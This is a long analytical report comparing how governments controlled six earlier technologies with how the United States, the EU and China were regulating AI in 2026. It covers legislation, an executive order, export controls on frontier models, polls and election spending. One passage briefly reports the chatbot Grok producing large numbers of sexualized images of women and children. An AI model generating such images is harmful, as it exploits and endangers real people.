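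Of the four tasks of steering, making decisions through a legislature probably suffers most from degraded deliberation, especially when the decision is to revise an existing law. There is fairly good evidence that polarized parties cause deadlock, but much weaker evidence that public debate polarized the parties, because voters often take their opinions from politicians and party conflict may be partly responsible for the public's hostility. Enforcement can suffer as badly when it requires millions of people to cooperate, and in that case American death records link the public's divisions to the outcome more directly.

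## What happened with earlier powerful technologies?

Six earlier attempts at control have longer records than the pandemic or a single session of Congress, from the first warnings to measured results. They concern nuclear tests, genetic engineering in laboratories, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, genetically modified crops, fossil fuels and social media. The quality of public debate and the results both varied widely.

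### Nuclear tests and milk teeth

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear weapons in the open air, and the fallout drifted around the world. An American test in March 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died that autumn. The US Atomic Energy Commission built the bombs and was also the public's main source of information about fallout. It kept much of its data secret and played down the danger.

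Scientists and residents in St. Louis, Missouri, created an independent source of data on fallout exposure. In December 1958, their Committee for Nuclear Information began asking parents to send in their children's milk teeth. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, behaves like calcium in the body and collects in growing teeth, so each tooth records exposure from around the time of the child's birth. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) describe the survey as combining research with a political movement to end the arms race.

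According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the committee announced in 1963 that strontium-90 in children had risen thirty-fold since 1951, and the physician Eric Reiss presented its results to the Senate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports a fifty-fold difference between children born in 1950 and those born in 1963. Senators can't have seen that figure, because children born in 1963 did not start losing their milk teeth until about 1969.

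Negotiators in Moscow agreed on a nuclear test ban treaty in July 1963 after only 12 days. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that they left out underground tests, which removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Soviet government. Each side could detect most other tests from a distance. The physicist Edward Teller testified against the treaty, and American military chiefs supported it on condition that underground testing continued. *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), from the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, reports extensive hearings and several weeks of debate before the Senate approved it 80 to 19 on September 24.

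The survey's influence is easy to exaggerate. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, it probably contributed to President Eisenhower's temporary halt to testing, but he had announced that halt in August 1958, before the committee began collecting teeth. President Kennedy was already seeking a treaty, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had given both governments a strong reason to talk. The survey probably did more to win over the public and the Senate. When Kennedy announced the agreement, he spoke of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones".

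The History News Network reports that average strontium-90 in milk teeth fell by half within four years. Strontium-90 takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity, so the drop came from a lack of new fallout rather than decay. But France and China did not sign the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, all underground, so the treaty controlled fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons.

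### Genetic engineering in Cambridge

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. In 1974 leading American biologists called for a pause on some experiments, fearing that altered bacteria might spread disease. About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the risk. The discussion was well informed but narrow, because the organisers kept to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines, which bound only institutions that received its funding.

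The NIH published its guidelines for recombinant DNA research on June 23, 1976. That day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a special laboratory. *Current Opinion*, published in the activist scientists' magazine Science for the People, credits the hearing partly to an exposé in a local weekly newspaper. According to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Mayor Alfred Vellucci told Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room, including himself, were laypeople. After a second hearing on July 7, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments.

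It also asked for a review board. The city manager rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected it to create antagonism (City of Cambridge, 1976). He chose eight residents who did not work on recombinant DNA, including a nurse, a physician and a structural engineer. After months of hearing from both sides, they recommended allowing the research under the federal guidelines and some extra local conditions. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* describes the Harvard biologist George Wald still objecting on the night of the verdict, when Vellucci asked for another 90-day ban and got 30 days.

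In February 1977 the council voted unanimously to make the recommendations law. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* notes that even Vellucci voted in favour. The ordinance (Cambridge City Council, 1977) covered private companies as well as universities and required institutions to write a manual of their procedures.

The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines at the end of 1978. Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology. The research was unusually easy to control because few laboratories did it and no large industry yet depended on it.

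### The ozone layer

Also in 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the high-altitude ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. American shoppers began avoiding the sprays, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. Producers resisted wider limits. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve CFC use by the end of the century.

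*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how the chemical industry first opposed a binding treaty and then helped make it a success. The best explanation is that DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, stood to gain from a treaty. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) points out that CFCs were becoming less profitable. DuPont also had promising replacements. Dialogue Earth reports that it had identified the leading alternative in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. The ozone hole and the threat of American regulation made some form of control likely, and an international treaty would create a market for the replacements and bind DuPont's foreign competitors too.

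In March 1988 DuPont refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Its chairman wrote that the scientific evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", in a letter quoted in the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. NJIT's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest* records that within the month the Senate had ratified the Montreal Protocol without a dissenting vote, a scientific panel had reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere, and DuPont had promised to stop production as substitutes became available. DuPont said it spent $500 million developing them over the next few years, according to MIT Technology Review.

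Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before researchers had confirmed that chlorine chemicals caused the ozone hole. By 2010 they had phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition between 2050 and 2070, according to ADST, an American association for diplomatic history. Scientists can detect violations by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported rising emissions of a banned CFC, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. DuPont's replacements for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments amended the treaty in 2016 to reduce those as well.

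### Modified crops in Europe

American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) soya and maize on a large scale in 1996, and shipments soon reached Europe. The shipments arrived at a bad time, because in March that year British ministers had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, after years of assurances that beef was safe.

The European Union (EU) approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops from October 1998 until 2004. In June 1999 five governments said they would block approvals until stricter rules on labelling and tracing were in place. The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case to the World Trade Organization, where a panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay. In 2015 the EU let its 28 members ban GM cultivation on their own territory, and 17 banned it throughout. European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially,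 an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

On GM crops, the public got its way against most expert advice on safety. A European Commission review in 2010, covering 130 research projects, concluded that GM crops were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones. Ignorance explains only part of the opposition. In 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate, and more than half of the people who sent in forms said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. These volunteers were probably more hostile than average. But the organisers also held discussion groups for people without strong views, who grew more doubtful as they learned more. Many critics also objected to corporate control of seeds, which a safety review can't settle.

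Controlling GM food also cost shoppers little, because they could buy conventional food at much the same price. Livestock farmers had no cheap substitute for imported soya, and Europe kept importing large quantities of GM soya for animal feed.

The EU has been slow to revise these rules. In 2018 its highest court ruled that they also covered gene editing, which can change a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. The Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and the European Parliament backed them by only 307 votes to 263 in February 2024. Governments adopted a final version in spring 2026, according to the European IP Helpdesk's *Council Adopts Regulation on New Genomic Techniques* (2026), and Parliament approved it on June 17. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) notes that large seed companies had long wanted this change, while campaign groups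 call it deregulation by the back door. Farmers' organisations also welcomed it, according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*, and the rules will apply two years after they enter into force.

### Fossil fuels and organised doubt

In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, close to today's central estimate. Industry had similar information. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes) examined forecasts that the company's scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003. Between 63 and 83 percent of the forecasts proved accurate, and on average they predicted warming of 0.2°C per decade. The main American oil and gas trade association had known of the danger since at least the 1950s, and the coal industry since at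 least the 1960s.

In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran said that Exxon publicly exaggerated the uncertainties and criticised climate models. Other companies did the same. In 1998, a group convened by the oil trade association drafted a plan that defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science. Unlike the lead industry, the oil companies could not control the research, which by the 1990s was public and extensive, so they tried to make it look less settled than it was.

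Climate policy faced other obstacles besides organised doubt. In July 1997 the US Senate, including members who accepted the science, voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. That December, governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions targets for rich countries. It took effect in 2005 without the United States. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a national limit on emissions by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025.

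Fossil fuels supplied more than four fifths of the world's energy for most of this period, and until the 2010s the alternatives usually cost much more. Controlling fossil fuels therefore threatened motorists and households as well as oil companies, as the Yellow Vests' revolt over diesel tax showed. Between 2010 and 2023 the cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by about 90 percent, partly because governments had subsidised early buyers.

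### Social media

American lawmakers made their main decision about social media before it existed. Section 230, part of a 1996 telecommunications act, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress passed the act by 414–16 in the House and 91–5 in the Senate, after a debate that focused more on online pornography than on this protection. Facebook appeared eight years later. The case fits the Collingridge dilemma because some of the world's richest companies depended on the immunity by the time its effects were apparent.

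The EU responded with the Digital Services Act, which the European Parliament passed in July 2022 by 539 votes to 54, six years after Russian operatives used Facebook to interfere in an American election. The act keeps a conditional immunity but makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create and open data to researchers. The European Commission opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023 and imposed a fine of €120 million two years later. One of the three breaches was that the blue checkmark on "verified" accounts misled users (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). PBS News' *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025) reported that the decision risked reviving a quarrel with Washington over free speech.

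Age limits have moved much faster. In November 2024 Australia's parliament took eight days to pass a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. The public had one day to send comments to the committee examining the bill. More than 140 experts had signed an open letter calling a ban too blunt, but in one poll 77 percent of Australians supported it. As with GM crops, the public prevailed over many experts, this time after very little formal deliberation.

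The ban took effect on December 10, 2025. Within weeks, platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, from eSafety, the national online safety regulator. That is roughly two accounts for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so many were probably spare or unused. The regulator's surveys are a better measure of the ban's effect.

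| Australians under 16 | Before the ban (percent) | Three months after (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Had a social media account | 52.4 | 42.1 |
| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9 | 81.5 |
| Felt they were missing out by not having social media | 43.3 | 36.3 |

Most children who already had accounts kept them or opened new ones. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* describes children repeating the same age check until they passed. Companies face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but eSafety must first prove in court that a platform failed to take "reasonable steps". A June study in a medical journal found that 85 percent of a group of teenagers still used restricted platforms. The government said that month that it might strengthen the law. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*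 (2026) reports that Reddit and a rights group argued in November that the ban violates the constitution's implied freedom of political communication.

Other governments moved ahead with limits before there were better results. French lawmakers voted in July 2026 to ban social media for children under 15, according to KSL's *France becomes the first EU country to ban social media for children*, and Britain plans a limit of 16 from spring 2027. In September the European Commission proposed barring children under 13 from having accounts and allowing those aged 13 to 15 only "mini accounts" run through their parents' accounts. *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026) notes that the plan still needs the support of the European Parliament and member states.

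### Comparing the six

The last column of the table shows the time from an early, prominent warning or controversy to the first major binding decision. The starting dates are judgement calls, especially for social media.

| Technology | Public debate | Main opponents of control | Substitute | Checking compliance | Result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Official secrecy, one independent survey | Some weapons scientists and officers | Underground tests | Easy from a distance | Fallout fell, testing continued | 9 (1954–63) |
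| Recombinant DNA | Narrow at Asilomar, open in Cambridge | University scientists | Safer experiments | Fairly easy, few laboratories | Research continued under rules | 3 (1974–77) |
| CFCs | Broad, with some industry doubt | Chemical companies, at first | Yes, from the same companies | Fairly easy, few factories | 98 percent phase-out by 2010 | 13 (1974–87) |
| GM crops in Europe | Lively and distrustful | Seed companies, exporting countries | Conventional crops | Fairly easy with genetic tests | Little cultivation, large imports | 2 (1996–98) |
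| Fossil fuels | Good science, organised doubt | Energy companies, many consumers | Expensive until the 2010s | Easy to measure, hard to punish | Emissions up by two thirds since 1990 | 26 (1979–2005) |
| Social media | Lively, with disputed evidence | Platforms, free-speech groups | Few, because friends must move too | Hard, especially for age | Few fines, small fall in children's use | 6 (2016–22) |

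Success in controlling earlier technologies tracked the availability of substitutes and how easily compliance could be checked more closely than the quality of public debate. The nuclear test ban succeeded despite official secrecy, while greenhouse gas emissions kept rising even though the science was public. Visible harm also helped, as with fallout in children's teeth and the ozone hole, but climate change has also caused plenty of visible harm without leading to comparable control.

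Leaded petrol is a test case outside the six. It had substitutes, few producers and a limited number of refineries to inspect, so by this reasoning control should have come early, but it took 48 years. One difference from CFCs is that DuPont could sell the CFC replacement, while alcohol fuel, a substitute for lead, would have benefited the lead companies' rivals. Another is that independent researchers studied the ozone layer from the start, which was not true of lead. A substitute seems to help most when the existing producers can profit from it and someone else is checking their claims.

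Public debate may also help to create substitutes. DuPont cut back its research on CFC alternatives in the early 1980s, when the threat of regulation faded, and revived it in 1986 as the threat returned. Public alarm about ozone depletion contributed to that threat. Treating substitutes and public debate as rival explanations therefore understates the influence of debate.

Another reason for caution is that the successes (the test ban, the Cambridge ordinance and the Montreal Protocol) all came before American partisan hostility reached its present level. The test ban also came before most of the fall in Americans' trust in their government. These cases show that institutions could act despite secrecy and industry-funded doubt, but they provide much less evidence about whether institutions can act when the parties are this hostile to each other.

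Hostility between Britain's parties had been falling when the House of Commons passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 by 463 votes to 3. Britain's greenhouse gas emissions are now about half their 1990 level, while American emissions have fallen by only a few percent. One would expect this difference if partisan hostility obstructs control. But Britain had already replaced much of its coal with gas in the 1990s, mainly for commercial reasons, and fewer political actors can block a government's policies there than in the United States. The comparison suggests that public debate matters, but doesn't show how much.

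Six cases are too few to separate so many causes. Four factors that are each present or absent, such as a substitute, easy verification, visible harm and good debate, can combine in 16 ways, and six cases cover at most six of them. The cases are also famous, so they favour dramatic successes and failures over technologies that officials regulated quietly or that nobody noticed. Still, they are evidence that wide knowledge does not guarantee control, as fossil fuels show, and that control does not always require a well-informed public from the start.

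Control is not always wise, either. If the experts are right about GM crops, Europe gave up useful plants to avoid a small risk, though it gave its citizens a choice many wanted. Nobody yet knows whether age limits improve children's wellbeing, and the Australian evaluation will run into 2028. Mistakes do less harm when a decision comes with a date for reconsidering it. Cambridge's moratorium had such a date, and its scientists waited about seven months. Europe's plant breeders will have waited about ten years between the court's ruling on gene editing and the start of the new rules.

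## Are governments steering AI now?

In 2026 American officials restricted a dangerous new AI capability about two months after noticing it, faster than in any of the six earlier cases. They did so without a new law. Congress has passed no general law on advanced AI, so state legislatures and the White House have made most of the American decisions. The European Union passed a general law in 2024, then postponed much of it six days before it was due to apply.

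### Who makes American AI law

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies competing with Chinese ones. Opponents, including 40 state attorneys general, objected that Congress had no federal rules to replace the state laws it would suspend. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

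The tally makes senators look more united than they were. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main backer, voted to remove it after his compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn failed. Senators also had to agree only that states should keep their powers, and could still disagree about what the rules for AI should be. Congress has agreed on rules for a narrower harm. The Take It Down Act, which passed the House by 409 votes to 2 that spring, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them.

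Republican leaders tried and failed to put another override of state laws into the annual defence bill that autumn. On December 11, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025). But a president can't cancel a state law by order. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the industry's largest campaign network still wanted a national rulebook that would override the states in November 2026.

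California and New York have passed laws on the most capable AI models, known as "frontier" models. California's law has been in force since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All developers of covered models must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's law, the RAISE Act, imposes similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

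Both laws mainly help governments notice problems. Neither requires a company to get permission before releasing a model, and the fines are small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the companies with the heaviest duties. But California's law came out of unusually careful deliberation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts to study the question, and legislators drew on the group's report for the bill that became law. A state department must recommend updates every year from 2027, which will give legislators a regular occasion to revise the law.

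### The June order and the withdrawn models

Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office, and his administration resisted new rules for more than a year. Mondaq, a legal news service, attributes the change of course to new frontier models, and the law firm King & Spalding mentions growing attention to their cyber capabilities. Anthropic's Mythos model had worried officials in Washington and Brussels since its launch in April 2026, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

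Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening section. Under the order, officials must develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may volunteer a model for testing. If it crosses the threshold, the government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "trusted partners", which use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure's defences. None of this authorizes compulsory licensing, according to a clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

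Officials and companies exchanged arguments and did some bargaining before Trump signed the order, but mostly in private. A May draft allowed the government 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that less than two weeks before the signing, Trump postponed a ceremony for a similar order because he feared it would dull America's technological edge.

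On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department invoked export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model. Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions* that the result is a licensing system in practice. The government can impose export controls quickly because Congress exempted most decisions under its 2018 export control law from public comment and the usual court review.

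The main argument for acting this way is speed. The EPA took three years to use its power to limit lead in petrol, which is far too long if a model can help criminals attack hospitals from the day of its release. Seger's threshold argument implies that such technologies need institutions able to act before the public has caught up. The restriction was also enforced. A powerful company took its best products off the market, and the government lifted the restriction within 19 days.

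However, steering also means deciding collectively and learning from mistakes. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The White House says it finished the voluntary framework on August 1, but it had not published the text by mid-October. On September 1, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for documents that would identify the participating companies and the framework's legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

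The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, because publishing them would help attackers and let companies train their models to pass, but it has much less reason to hide which companies take part or what law it relies on. Unless officials publish their reasons, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic got its models back because it had fixed a danger, because officials had exaggerated the danger, or because it had lobbied well. Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. Allen accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that limit how it may use their technology, and Anthropic had already gone to court against the Pentagon in one such dispute.

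Companies have their own reasons to want clearer rules. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) says some in the industry long for a return to Biden-style regulation. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers Trump's order a useful framework whose main fault is that it is voluntary. A statute could keep the classified tests and add published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. It would also last longer, because the next president can revoke Trump's order as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's.

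### What the public wants

Congress can't easily blame its inaction on a divided public. In October 2026, 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12 percent wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, but other surveys found similar support for regulation. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency. A Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters wanted new regulations and thought both the administration and Congress took the risks too lightly.

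The parties' supporters differ more in how worried they are (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026; YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

| View, in autumn 2026 | Democrats (percent) | Independents (percent) | Republicans (percent) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want more regulation of AI | 74 | 56 | 61 | Navigator Research |
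| Think AI is developing too quickly | 76 | not given | 54 | Labow |
| Call the risks of AI very serious | 53 | 45 | 29 | YouGov |
| Feel more anxious than hopeful about AI | 46 | 39 | 34 | Navigator Research |

"More regulation" is easy to support because it commits nobody to a particular rule or sacrifice. Agreement weakens when pollsters mention what people might have to give up. A Politico poll found that 63 percent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. In Labow's poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans prioritized keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, but they disagreed more about the environment and competition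 with other countries.

These polls show distrust more clearly than hostility. In the same poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent said neither party could do a good job. When Navigator asked people to choose up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48 percent picked independent experts, 33 percent a new federal agency, and 21 percent AI companies.

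AI is also a low priority for most voters. The share who ranked it among the five issues most deserving of government attention rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 21 percent in October 2026, but 61 percent chose inflation. A legislator who ignores AI therefore risks little, even though most voters want action. Party leaders may also be further apart than their supporters. Newsweek scored members of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), and on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Low attention and disagreement among politicians explain the lack of a federal law better than hostility among ordinary citizens does.

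### Campaign money and the midterms

AI companies and their investors tried to influence who would write any such law. They worked largely through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. One of two competing networks, Leading the Future, wants light regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. All AI super PACs together spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

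The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters wanted light regulation. After the primaries both networks became cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

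On November 3 the Democrats won control of Congress. Twelve competitive races with AI or cryptocurrency money had results by the next day, and the side those industries backed had lost nine of them (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Of the $74.7 million spent on losers, about $64 million came from crypto groups in a single Senate race in Ohio. The table lists some of the races in which AI groups spent more than $500,000. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger rules.

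| Race | AI group | Spending | Side taken | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | For the Republican | Democrat |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Just over $1 million | For the Republican | Democrat |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 | For the Republican | Democrat |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 | Against the Republican | Democrat |
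| Colorado 8th District | Public First | $600,000 | Against the Republican | Democrat |

The table can't show whether the elections were partly a revolt against AI, because the Democrat won all five races whichever group had paid. Chow (2026) interprets them that way in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and may be right. But Democrats were winning almost everywhere, including a net gain of 262 seats in state legislatures, where AI groups' spending on Congress was not an issue. Big spenders with other interests also lost, as Gioino (2026) reports in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’*. Rising prices or Trump's unpopularity would have produced much the same results.

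The advertising makes the effect of AI even harder to isolate. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) found that television and digital ads paid for by Public First and Leading the Future largely avoided the subject of AI. A voter who rejected a candidate after seeing such an ad was not necessarily rejecting the sponsor's views on regulation. Win rates, in contrast, can overstate a group's influence, because groups can raise them by donating to candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the main crypto network won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

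A better test would check whether the swing to the Democrats was larger in places where a company had proposed a data centre than in similar places where none had. Whatever caused the results, they gave the next Congress more members who favour regulation. Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, for example, wants a cabinet-level AI agency and a ban on superintelligence. But any bill will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

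### Votes on data centres

Local ballot measures give clearer evidence, because voters voted directly on AI's infrastructure. On November 3, they sided with limits on data centres in 40 of 41 contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 measures that favoured development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement.

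The places that voted were not a representative sample of the country. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, and people are most likely to organise a vote where a project has already annoyed them. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory. Still, opposition extends beyond the towns that voted. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 71 percent of Ohioans in an October university poll favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

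Voters' complaints were mostly about water, electricity, noise and land, which residents can judge without understanding how an AI model works. On these matters the towns completed the first three tasks of steering. They noticed a problem, made a binding decision and can enforce it by refusing planning permission. The moratoriums, like the one in Cambridge in 1976, also include a date for reconsidering them.

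The towns can't control AI itself. A developer rejected by one Ohio town can build in another, and the models trained there will still reach the first town. Widespread bans might slow the industry by making sites scarce, but they would affect dangerous and harmless models alike. Planning law is one of the few powers over AI that ordinary voters can use directly.

### Europe postpones its own law

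The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, sets rules according to risk. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It allows "high-risk" uses, including software that screens job applicants or assesses people for loans, but makers must test and document their systems and make sure a person can oversee them. Separate rules cover general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess serious risks and report incidents. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models that August. Most of the high-risk duties were to follow on August 2, 2026.

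The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates: December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys. The amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and AI systems that generate sexual images of children. These bans began to apply on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

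Supporters can call all this sensible revision. The act relies on technical standards to define what counts as adequate testing or record-keeping, and the European standards bodies had not finished them. Several governments were also late to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without the delay, companies would have risked fines for breaching duties that nobody had spelled out. Legislators also made the law stricter where new evidence justified it. Around the start of 2026, Grok, the chatbot on X, produced large numbers of sexualized images of women and children, and the EU had a ban in force within a year.

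Critics see the Omnibus as a retreat. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The Trump administration was threatening tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American firms. More than a hundred civil society groups then opposed the Omnibus, saying it weakened citizens' rights. The high-risk duties had never applied, so there was no experience to show that they worked badly. The EPA, by contrast, had data to base its decision on when it tightened its limits on lead.

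Missing standards probably made some delay unavoidable, and the pressure probably made it easier to agree on a long one. Systems on the market before the duties begin are mostly exempt until their makers change them substantially, so the delay gives employers and banks another 16 months to install software that may escape the rules for years. This fits Collingridge's account of entrenchment. If the standards are ready by late 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again, the case for calling the policy a retreat will be much stronger.

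The EU took about eight months to amend the AI Act after the Commission proposed the change in November 2025, so the European record gives little support to the idea that hostile parties stop a legislature from revising technology law. The work between passing the law and applying it slowed the EU, and that work depends more on technical staff than on public debate.

### China as a comparison

China regulates AI with little open public debate, and it imposed binding rules on chatbots before the United States or the EU did. Since August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass security assessments and register with the authorities. Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-made content. Regulators do publish drafts and accept comments, and they softened the 2023 rules after companies and academics objected.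 But those rules also require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so enforcement protects the Communist Party as well as the public.

Even so, limiting debate has not made every decision quick. The government included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it. In November 2026 its economic planning agency was still promising to speed up AI legislation, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

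The greater weakness may be in noticing problems. A government that punishes people for unwelcome news will hear fewer independent warnings, much as American officials heard few about the dangers of lead while the lead industry paid for the research. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness that turned out to be COVID-19.

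## Can states agree on limits when their publics are divided?

The United States can use export controls to restrict American models, and China can restrict Chinese ones through registration rules, but neither government can regulate the other's developers. If a technology is dangerous wherever people build it, governments need to agree on limits, and each must also win consent at home.

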